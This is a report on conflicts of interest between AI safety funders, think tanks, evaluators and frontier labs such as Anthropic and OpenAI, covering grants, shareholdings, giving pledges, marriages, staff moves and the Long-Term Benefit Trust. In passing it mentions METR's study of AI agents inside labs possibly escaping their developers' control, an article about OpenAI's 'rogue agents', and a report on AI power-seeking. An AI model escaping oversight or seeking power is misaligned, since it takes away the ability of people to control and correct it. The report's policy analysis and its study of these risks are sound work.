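# Financial and personal ties between AI safety policy actors and frontier AI companies

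## The organizations involved and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI safety policy aims to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence through laws, standards and government testing. Its advocates work mostly at a fairly small set of funders, think tanks, advocacy groups, evaluators and government offices, known collectively as safety-aligned policy actors. The rules they propose would apply mainly to frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these actors have ties to the labs. Some own shares in a lab or once gave one money, some are former employees, and some are married to or close friends with lab leaders.

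Observers disagree sharply about the consequences of these ties. Some critics think they bias regulation in favor of the established labs over smaller competitors. Others think they make safety groups too lenient toward the labs. People in the field often reply that members of a small community with a shared worry were bound to end up working both at the labs and in safety policy, and that ordinary safeguards can handle the result. The argument intensified in 2025 and 2026, as Anthropic's rising share price and its move toward a stock market listing increased the amount of money at stake.

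### The funder and the groups around it

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which assesses charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna chairs it, and Good Ventures remains its main source of money. When announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, for causes ranging from malaria to the treatment of farm animals, and that its AI safety work began in 2015. It also argued that AI safety needs philanthropy because the rewards of advancing AI go quickly to the leading company, while the risks are uncertain, distant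 and fall on other people. Its case for funding this work therefore rests on the premise that labs left to compete will spend too little on safety.

Several organizations in the dispute relied on this money in their early years. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people with technical knowledge for about ten weeks, helps them find a host in Congress, a federal department or a think tank, and then pays them while they work there for a year or two. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class, according to an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, which recommends giving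 to Horizon, counts more than 50 fellows who had gone into policy jobs.

Zwetsloot had earlier helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service whose subjects include the AI workforce. Open Philanthropy was its main funder too, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. RAND, a much older and larger nonprofit research institution, began with work for the US Air Force after the Second World War and now advises governments on a wide range of policy. It has hosted Horizon fellows. Its work on testing AI systems deals mostly with how people might misuse them, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which announced a joint grant to the two organizations.

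### The evaluators and the companies

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, especially what they can do on their own over long tasks. It is funded mainly by donations, with a small income from contract work. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot study, the Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Why donate?* describes the study, which examined the risk that AI agents inside the labs might escape their developers' control.

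The British AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the government. Ministers set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. They renamed it in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on security risks, according to *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), by the trade association techUK. AISI tests models before release, but it cannot order a company to hand one over. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as highly effective so far and reliant on the labs' goodwill.

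Its American counterpart has had three names. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) reported the effects of the change in terminology at NASA. This report uses the name CAISI because it is less confusing and most of the events relevant to the staff's company ties took place under that name. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include voluntary testing agreements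 with developers, evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and serving as industry's main point of contact in government. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader.

None of these three evaluators can compel a lab to do anything. An evaluator that annoys a lab may lose its access, which puts pressure even on staff who own no shares in the company and have no friends there. This pressure differs from a conflict of interest in the usual sense because nobody gains privately by giving in to it, but the two are easy to confuse.

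OpenAI and Anthropic are the labs that come up most often. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million in 2017. OpenAI now sells ChatGPT and the models behind it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 with the declared aim of putting safety first. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are outside the company's management, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that CAISI began informal testing work with both companies early in the second Trump administration. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced CAISI's later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

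### Effective altruism

Many of the people at these organizations have a background in effective altruism, a movement that formed around 2010 among philosophers, donors and charity analysts. Its members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Coefficient Giving takes a typical approach, comparing causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). AI risk scored high on importance and neglectedness because it might be enormous and almost nobody was working on it, which is a large part of why effective altruists took it up years before most governments did. Open Philanthropy also funded the movement itself, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy has noted. When ChatGPT appeared in late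 2022 and officials suddenly wanted advice, a good share of the people who had worked on the subject for several years came from this network. Others from the network had joined the labs. This shared background probably explains much of the overlap, though not everyone in these posts is an effective altruist, and some who share the movement's concerns avoid the label.

### What a conflict of interest is

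The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a standard definition of conflict of interest in 2003. Under its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, officials have a conflict when they hold "private-capacity interests which could improperly influence the performance of their official duties". An official can therefore have a conflict without having been improperly influenced. Besides financial interests, family ties, friendships and membership of organizations count if a reasonable person would expect them to sway the official. A negotiation over a future job also counts.

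An *actual* conflict exists when a person's current duties involve their private interest. A food inspector who is due to inspect her brother's café has one, however strict she means to be. A *potential* conflict is one that would arise if the person's duties changed. A school governor who owns part of a roofing firm has a potential conflict, which becomes actual when the governors have to choose a roofer. In a *perceived* conflict (the OECD's word is "apparent"), the interest seems able to influence the decision but cannot. For example, a hospital's purchasing manager might order from a company in which her colleagues believe her husband holds shares, although he sold them years ago. The shares can't influence her, but her colleagues have no way of knowing that, so they trust the purchase less.

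In AI policy, a potential conflict of interest can easily become an actual one. A researcher who keeps shares from an old job at an AI lab has a potential conflict while she writes about shipping, and it becomes actual once she takes on a paper about AI developers' liability.

In all these cases, the conflict describes a person's position and does not show wrongdoing. The OECD says explicitly that a conflict is not in itself corruption, and its guidelines use other terms, such as misconduct or abuse of office, when a private interest has compromised someone's work. The inspector has a conflict even if she gives her brother's café the grade it deserves. Outsiders can usually establish that a conflict exists from share registers, employment histories and marriages. It is far harder to establish that the conflict changed a decision, because they would have to know what the same person would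 have decided without it.

The OECD wrote its definition for public officials, and most of the actors in this dispute are not officials. A private foundation may give its money to whomever it likes within the law. But funders, think tanks and evaluators ask legislators and the public to treat their advice as disinterested, and people rely on it as such, so the idea carries over reasonably well. Each organization's duty is to its declared mission and to those who depend on its judgement. It is less clear how closely a private nonprofit should have to follow civil service standards, and the two sides disagree about this.

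### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. For example, a city taxi board might stop issuing licences because the owners of existing cabs want it to, while citing passenger safety as the reason. Capture can lead to weak rules, gentle enforcement, or incumbent-favouring rules, which burden new or smaller competitors more than the established companies they cover. A company's support for strict regulation therefore does not by itself show that the regulation is in the public interest. Conflicts of interest are one possible route to capture, and the OECD's examples of a conflict include a regulator that becomes "too closely aligned to the business entities it is intended to supervise". But either can occur without the other, because a conflict describes the position of a person or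 organization, while capture describes how the rules turn out. A regulator with no private stake in an industry can come to share its views after years of relying on it for information, and an official with a large stake can still write a good rule.

### The four remedies

Disclosure means telling an employer, or the public, about the interest. The OECD expects officials to do this in writing when they take up a post, regularly afterwards, and whenever their circumstances change. Disclosure need not always be public, but the case for publishing it is stronger for more senior officials. It is the easiest remedy and the weakest, and the OECD warns that registering an interest does not resolve the conflict. Readers who learn that a policy paper was written by someone with shares in a lab know to read it carefully, but not how much to discount its claims.

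A person who recuses themselves keeps the interest but stays out of decisions it affects. This can mean not voting, leaving the room during the discussion, or not receiving the papers. The OECD recommends recusal for conflicts that are unlikely to come up often. It works poorly when the conflict covers most of the job. For example, an official in charge of AI policy whose spouse works at a frontier lab could stay out of decisions about a contract with that lab, but could hardly stay out of AI policy altogether.

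Divestment means selling the interest or giving it away. This is the cleanest solution for shares, though shares in a company not yet listed on a stock exchange can be hard to sell. It does not work for personal ties such as marriage and friendship. One alternative for shares is a blind trust, whose manager runs the assets without telling the owner what is in them. A blind trust helps little if it holds a single large stake that the manager cannot easily sell, since the owner knows the stake is still there.

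The remaining option is to exclude the person from the post, either by not appointing them or by a later transfer or resignation. Under the guidelines, an official should resign when a serious conflict has no other solution. Exclusion is certain to work, but the government loses the person's knowledge. The OECD cautions that overly strict rules may deter people from public office. Its *Conflict of interest* counts the transfer of skills as a benefit of movement between government and other sectors, but adds that most member countries do not know whether they are controlling the risks. The loss may be unusually large in AI. According to Founders Pledge, fewer than one in a hundred people who complete a doctorate in AI go into government, and a ban on anyone who has worked at a lab would shrink the pool further.

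### Two questions about the ties

The first question in the dispute is whether funders, think tanks and officials with ties to a lab give different advice than they would without those ties. Cases where the lab's interests match the aims of safety policy offer little evidence, because biased and unbiased advisers would recommend the same thing. The useful evidence comes from cases where the two conflict, such as when a lab opposes a bill or a test result embarrasses it.

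The second question is whether the people concerned have handled their ties adequately, judging by what they disclosed, which holdings they sold and which decisions they stayed out of. An organization might give sound advice while hiding a conflict that its audience had a right to know about, or it might disclose everything and still be biased.

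## The documented ties of money, family and employment

Both sides of the dispute accept most of the facts about the ties. Company filings, funders' statements or the people concerned confirm the main facts. Others come from press reports, and a few widely circulated figures, especially the current value of Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, are outsiders' estimates.

### The grant to OpenAI

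In March 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI a grant of $30 million over three years, which came with a board seat. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, held the seat from 2017 to 2021, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Open Philanthropy itself announced both the grant and the seat, and said at the time that it expected the partnership to do more good than the money, because it would gain some influence over how a leading lab approached safety.

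Open Philanthropy had a vote on OpenAI's board for about four years, but its grant gave it no shares and no claim on the profits from ChatGPT, so it had no financial reason to favor OpenAI afterwards. Moskovitz also fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business, according to a New York Times story excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026).

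### The first investors in Anthropic

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021. The company announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round and that Moskovitz took part. Both men were already among the largest private donors to AI safety. Tallinn had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, and he also funds many smaller safety organizations. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a news report from before the stock market listing, still included him among the early investors who stood to gain from it.

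Two of the people who paid for much of the outside work on AI safety owned part of a frontier lab from its first year. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should now slow down. But unlike a grant, an investment gains or loses value with the company, whatever the investor's motive.

The funder also had ties to Anthropic's board. Moskovitz was a non-voting board observer, the New York Times reported. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was a full director until May 2024. For some years, he helped decide which AI policy groups received money while also helping oversee a company that those groups might want regulated. Anthropic confirmed his board role when it announced his departure.

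The largest early investor in Anthropic with links to effective altruism was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which invested $500 million. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also a major donor to work on AI risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The managers of the bankruptcy ended this tie in 2024 by selling the Anthropic shares, and they used the proceeds to repay customers. Mathews and Goldman give the price as $884 million, which covers only the first and larger of two sales. Some groups that Bankman-Fried had funded had relied on promised grants that never arrived, and others had to return money they had already received. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that the organizations now expecting Anthropic money remain very aware of that episode.

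### What the Moskovitz stake is worth

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman confirmed the transfer to the New York Times but declined to name the nonprofit, which makes the holding hard to check. American nonprofits file public tax returns, and a private foundation has to list its investments in them, but finding the return requires knowing which nonprofit filed it. The company's filings don't necessarily identify the nonprofit either. Listing rules require a company to name its directors, its executives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, but an early investor with a smaller stake need not be named unless he sells shares in the offering.

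Press reports valued the stake at about $500 million at the time of the transfer. The New York Times wrote in November 2026 that it would be worth billions of dollars, and one critic has put it at $7.7 billion.

The critic's figure can be roughly checked against the reported one. Anthropic was worth $60 billion in January 2025, so a $500 million stake would have been about 0.83 percent of the company. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the November 2026 listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, at which a 0.83 percent stake would have been worth $12.5 billion. But issuing new shares shrinks the percentage held by everyone who doesn't buy more. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) calculates from the final prospectus that the listing and a private sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, almost all of it for new shares. That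 alone would have cut an older holder's percentage by about 8 percent in relative terms, and there were several funding rounds before it.

For the nonprofit's stake to be worth $7.7 billion at the listing, its share of Anthropic must have fallen from 0.83 to 0.51 percent, a dilution of nearly 40 percent. This is plausible given how often Anthropic raised money. A value of $7 billion to $12 billion seems a fair guess, provided that the $500 million figure is about right and the nonprofit has not sold any shares. Even $12 billion would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic. By Zinner's account, Amazon holds 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent.

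A charity can own shares in a company without having a vote on how it is run. According to contracts attached to Anthropic's filing, two charitable shareholders have given Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, an irrevocable right to vote their shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). They still gain or lose with the share price.

### The pledges of Anthropic's founders and employees

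Until recently, most AI safety funding came from the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook. Much larger sums may now come from lab employees who own company shares through their jobs.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Together they held roughly 1.69 billion shares before the listing, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $140 billion, and 80 percent of that is about $112 billion, the figure Pollard reported.

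The pledge did not change during 2026, but its value tripled. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, a pool of shares the company set aside in October 2026, gained value in the same way.

| Price used | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 funding round, company valued at $380 billion | $38 billion (Transformer) | did not yet exist |
| Last private price before the October 2026 filing, about $59 a share | $79 billion (Sataua) | $50 billion (Sataua) |
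| Offer price in November 2026, $83 a share | $112 billion (Pollard) | $70 billion (847 million shares at $83) |

Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, by Pollard's count. A tenth of the founders' pledge would exceed that.

Anthropic's filing describes the founders' giving pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients still undecided. A lock-up prevents the founders from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). Founders who honor the pledge in full would still help control Anthropic, because a company jointly owned by the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. Each founder remains a member of that company as long as he or she keeps at least 2 percent of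 the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing.

Anthropic's employees, who number about 5,300, have also made pledges, and the company matches their gifts of equity with further shares. Faisal reports that about half of them take part, and that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. He cites a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and the company will add $53 billion. The shares have since traded lower, closing at $87.64 on November 23.

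Most of this money has not reached anyone. Many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027. But Transformer reported that in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of stock, so donors may already have some of the expected money.

It is also unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety. Donors with this background often favor global health and animal welfare, and the US Treasury secretary has said that one founder will soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children. But safety groups have small budgets, so even a small share would matter a great deal to them. One percent of the founders' pledge is about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient spends on all its causes in an ordinary year.

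Several intermediaries can direct such gifts. Coefficient now runs pooled funds for causes including AI safety, and invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise people who want to make large gifts in this field. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written publicly that many of the company's employees move in the same social circles as people in AI safety, and that these employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims.

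Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given a total of $401,250 to the campaigns of four such candidates, according to Transformer's analysis of federal records. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient is its main funder.

### The Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation

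The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund belongs to the company, unlike the founders' and employees' gifts. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) sets out the terms. The fund starts with 5 percent of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic estimates that the fund and the earlier pledges would together commit roughly a fifth of its shares to public benefit.

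Anthropic chose to make the fund a limited liability company that it owns outright. A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code may not support political candidates, and if it is a private foundation it must pay out around 5 percent of its assets each year. Neither rule applies to an ordinary company. Anthropic says it wants flexibility because the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would run the fund or receive its money. If the fund gives to safety groups, they will be taking money from a company's subsidiary, which is a closer tie than a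 gift from a wealthy employee.

OpenAI's equivalent, the OpenAI Foundation, is older and has a different legal form. It is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and a restructuring in October 2025 left it with a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks the foundation's causes overlap substantially with Coefficient's. The foundation's grantees depend on an organization that appoints OpenAI's directors and whose wealth is largely OpenAI stock.

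The best-known estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who in May 2026 put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. If the owners paid out a tenth each year, that would come to $37 billion. Berger uses a similar figure, $40 billion, and points out that it is still less than a tenth of all American philanthropy. Both figures depend on share prices holding up and people keeping their promises. Such projections are loose, and Ransohoff's own model reaches nearly $100 billion a year if valuations double and donors pay out faster.

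### A worked example of exposure

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of the labs' valuations, because the groups that examine the labs will increasingly be funded by money made from lab shares. A simple calculation for the Moskovitz stake shows how large the effect might be.

Suppose that a foundation holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, the critic's estimate, and each year gives away 10 percent of whatever the stock is then worth. It gives $770 million a year. If the share price halves, the holding falls to $3.85 billion and the annual giving to $385 million, so grantees lose $385 million a year. In general, the yearly loss is

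*loss = value of the stake × share paid out each year × fall in the price*

and here that is $7.7 billion × 0.10 × 0.50.

Coefficient is on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and the loss would be 19 percent of that. About half of the $2 billion is a single allocation to the health charities that GiveWell recommends, and Coefficient has described this increase as a one-off surge. The loss would be 39 percent of the remaining $1 billion or so, which is a better guide to a normal year.

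The answer depends heavily on the payout rate and the value of the stake. A payout of 5 percent is closer to what American law requires of private foundations, and the stake would have been worth $12.5 billion without any dilution.

| Stake | Paid out each year | Yearly loss if the price halves | Compared with $2 billion | Compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.7 billion | 5% | $193 million | 10% | 19% |
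| $7.7 billion | 10% | $385 million | 19% | 39% |
| $12.5 billion | 10% | $625 million | 31% | 63% |

All three rows assume, perhaps wrongly, that the unnamed nonprofit pays for the same work as Coefficient. If it funds something else, or has already sold the stock and bought something safer, Coefficient's grantees lose nothing when Anthropic's share price falls. TNW noted that Coefficient's giving so far has come overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune, and Berger has said that his organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The calculation also assumes that giving follows the share price immediately, but many foundations smooth their spending over several years.

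One omission works in the opposite direction. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has spent heavily on AI, and its shares would probably fall in any slump that halved Anthropic's price. The donors' other wealth would then shrink too, and could not easily fill the gap.

The same formula gives a much smaller result for a single law. If a bill reduced Anthropic's value by 2 percent, the foundation in the example would have about $15 million less to give each year. That is a significant sum for a small think tank but under 2 percent of Coefficient's normal budget. On these numbers, a funder in this position would have a strong financial interest in avoiding an AI crash but only a weak one in the outcome of most individual bills.

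### Marriage, friendship and shared houses

The closest personal tie between a safety funder and a lab is Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Her brother Dario is the company's chief executive. Mathews and Goldman reported that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and that the couple lived with him while they were engaged. All three shared a house when Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky headed, promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario Amodei was then a senior researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement and the shared house in its own account of the grant.

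The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, so Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei became a tie to that company instead. By Faisal's figures, each founder kept about 240 million shares after the listing, which makes her holding worth around $20 billion at the offer price. If she keeps her pledge, about $4 billion of that will remain. Under the OECD's definition, an official whose spouse had such a holding would have a conflict of interest in any decision about Anthropic. However, Karnofsky no longer works for the funder. He now works at Anthropic, where his financial interest aligns with his employer's.

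Other links run through the effective altruism movement. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, was formerly married to Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the movement. She, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ben Mann, another member of Anthropic's founding team, published a post in 2019 explaining why he now considered himself an effective altruist. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. According to Transformer, that was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

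The conference figure amounts to well under 1 percent of Anthropic's present staff, and the Amodeis have publicly distanced themselves from the movement. Attending the same conference is a much weaker tie than a marriage or a shareholding. Still, taken together, these links make it likely that people who work on AI safety outside Anthropic will know someone inside it, which is much less true of the other labs.

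### Moves from the funder to the labs

Three well-known people have left Open Philanthropy or Coefficient for a lab or its foundation. Karnofsky's move was the most prominent. After leaving Open Philanthropy, he spent part of 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman reported it the following month, after he had updated his online profile, and Anthropic confirmed it. He is a "member of technical staff" and reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than to his wife or brother-in-law.

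Anthropic hired him to help with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models, and he led the development of the version published in February 2026. That version recommends that the leading labs have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. He is also a founder of the largest funder of AI safety, so he has helped write the terms on which outside groups, some of them funded by that organization, may check a frontier lab.

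Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, for Anthropic in November 2025, a move he announced himself. He is a philosopher who wrote one of the best-known reports on why advanced AI might seek power. His job at Anthropic is to help shape the character and values the company tries to give Claude.

Jacob Trefethen oversaw health research grants at Coefficient before the OpenAI Foundation hired him to lead its work on using AI to prevent disease. Berger confirmed the move and said that the two organizations compare notes. Neither job involves AI safety rules, so the move is stronger evidence of a connection between the two funders than of bias in anyone's policy advice.

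All three moved from the funder to the labs. Three cases from a staff of well over a hundred are too few to show how common such moves are, but they mean that some of Coefficient's grantmakers now assess work about companies that employ their former colleagues and, in one case, their former boss. A grantmaker who hopes to follow them has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. The OECD counts negotiations over a future job as a private interest, but outsiders have almost no way to detect the hope of one.

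### The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, is the main tie between the company and the think tanks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", meaning that they are not supposed to gain from the company's success. Their tie therefore gives them a role in governance but no shares. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

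Anthropic named the first five trustees in 2023, and it has announced three more since 2025.

| Trustee | Main outside post when appointed | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group | 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, which housed several effective altruism projects | 2023 |
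| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank | 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution and former chair of the Federal Reserve | after 2025 |

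The first trustees came mostly from effective altruism and charities close to it. Open Philanthropy had given money to RAND, the Alignment Research Center and Effective Ventures, and the evaluator METR grew out of a team at Christiano's center. Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy emerged. So in 2023, many of the trustees meant to hold Anthropic to its mission belonged to organizations that had received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an Anthropic investor. Matheny left the trust within months, and Christiano left in the spring of 2024.

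The newer trustees have backgrounds in national security, law and economics. Fontaine brought experience from the National Security Council, the State Department and Congress, and Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to AI's growing importance for national security. Cuéllar was a California Supreme Court justice before he went to Carnegie, and he had already announced plans to step down from Carnegie when the trust appointed him, according to Anthropic (2026). Bernanke appears to have been chosen mainly for his knowledge of how economies react to upheaval, judging by Daniela Amodei's remarks when Anthropic welcomed him. These three and Shah appear to hold all the occupied seats.

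The trust has moved away from effective altruism, but its ties to the policy world have, if anything, become more important. RAND, Carnegie and the Center for a New American Security all publish work on AI policy that legislators read, and each has had a chief executive or president who was also helping to choose a frontier lab's directors. Trustees who own no shares do not gain from a higher share price, but they have accepted responsibility for the company's conduct, so researchers at a think tank led by a trustee may find it awkward to publish a report concluding that the company has behaved badly.

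## The view that the ties produce rules favouring established companies

Critics on the left and the right argue that the ties between safety groups and labs lead to rules that protect the largest AI companies from competition. They say that safety advocates issue warnings, the government responds with expensive requirements, and the richest labs are best able to meet them. The argument reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

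### The fellows in Congress

Politico found that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help prepare AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal had recently proposed requiring companies to have a government licence to work on advanced AI. His Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

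Tim Stretton directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where those funders might gain. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest.

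Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that they did not need to hold any particular worldview.

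Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not show that any of them changed a bill. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on licensing. Heinrich's office said that senior staff supervised its fellows, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, but it did not show that any of them had changed a bill either. One had worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

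Politico had better evidence about RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a philanthropic network and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI. RAND confirmed the email but said the money had not influenced its recommendations. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, also urged Congress to adopt licensing, and he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that September.

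But the two labs disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". So Matheny, who was about to help oversee Anthropic, was recommending a policy that Clark had publicly rejected. This doesn't fit the idea that RAND was passing on Anthropic's wishes, although a licensing law might still have helped Anthropic.

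### Cruz, Sacks and OpenAI

In the summer of 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, extended the accusation to federal agencies. He wrote to four of them, including the Commerce Department, to ask about AI staff paid by outside organizations. The agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under President Biden's executive order on AI with only 150 new AI hires, and Cruz suspected that fellows had made up for the shortage of staff. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* quotes his conclusion that large AI companies were pursuing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. His examples were fellowships paid for by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Dustin Moskovitz, whom he identified as a Facebook billionaire and a leader of effective altruism. Neither man was running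 a frontier lab, but Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic, which would have been a better basis for the charge.

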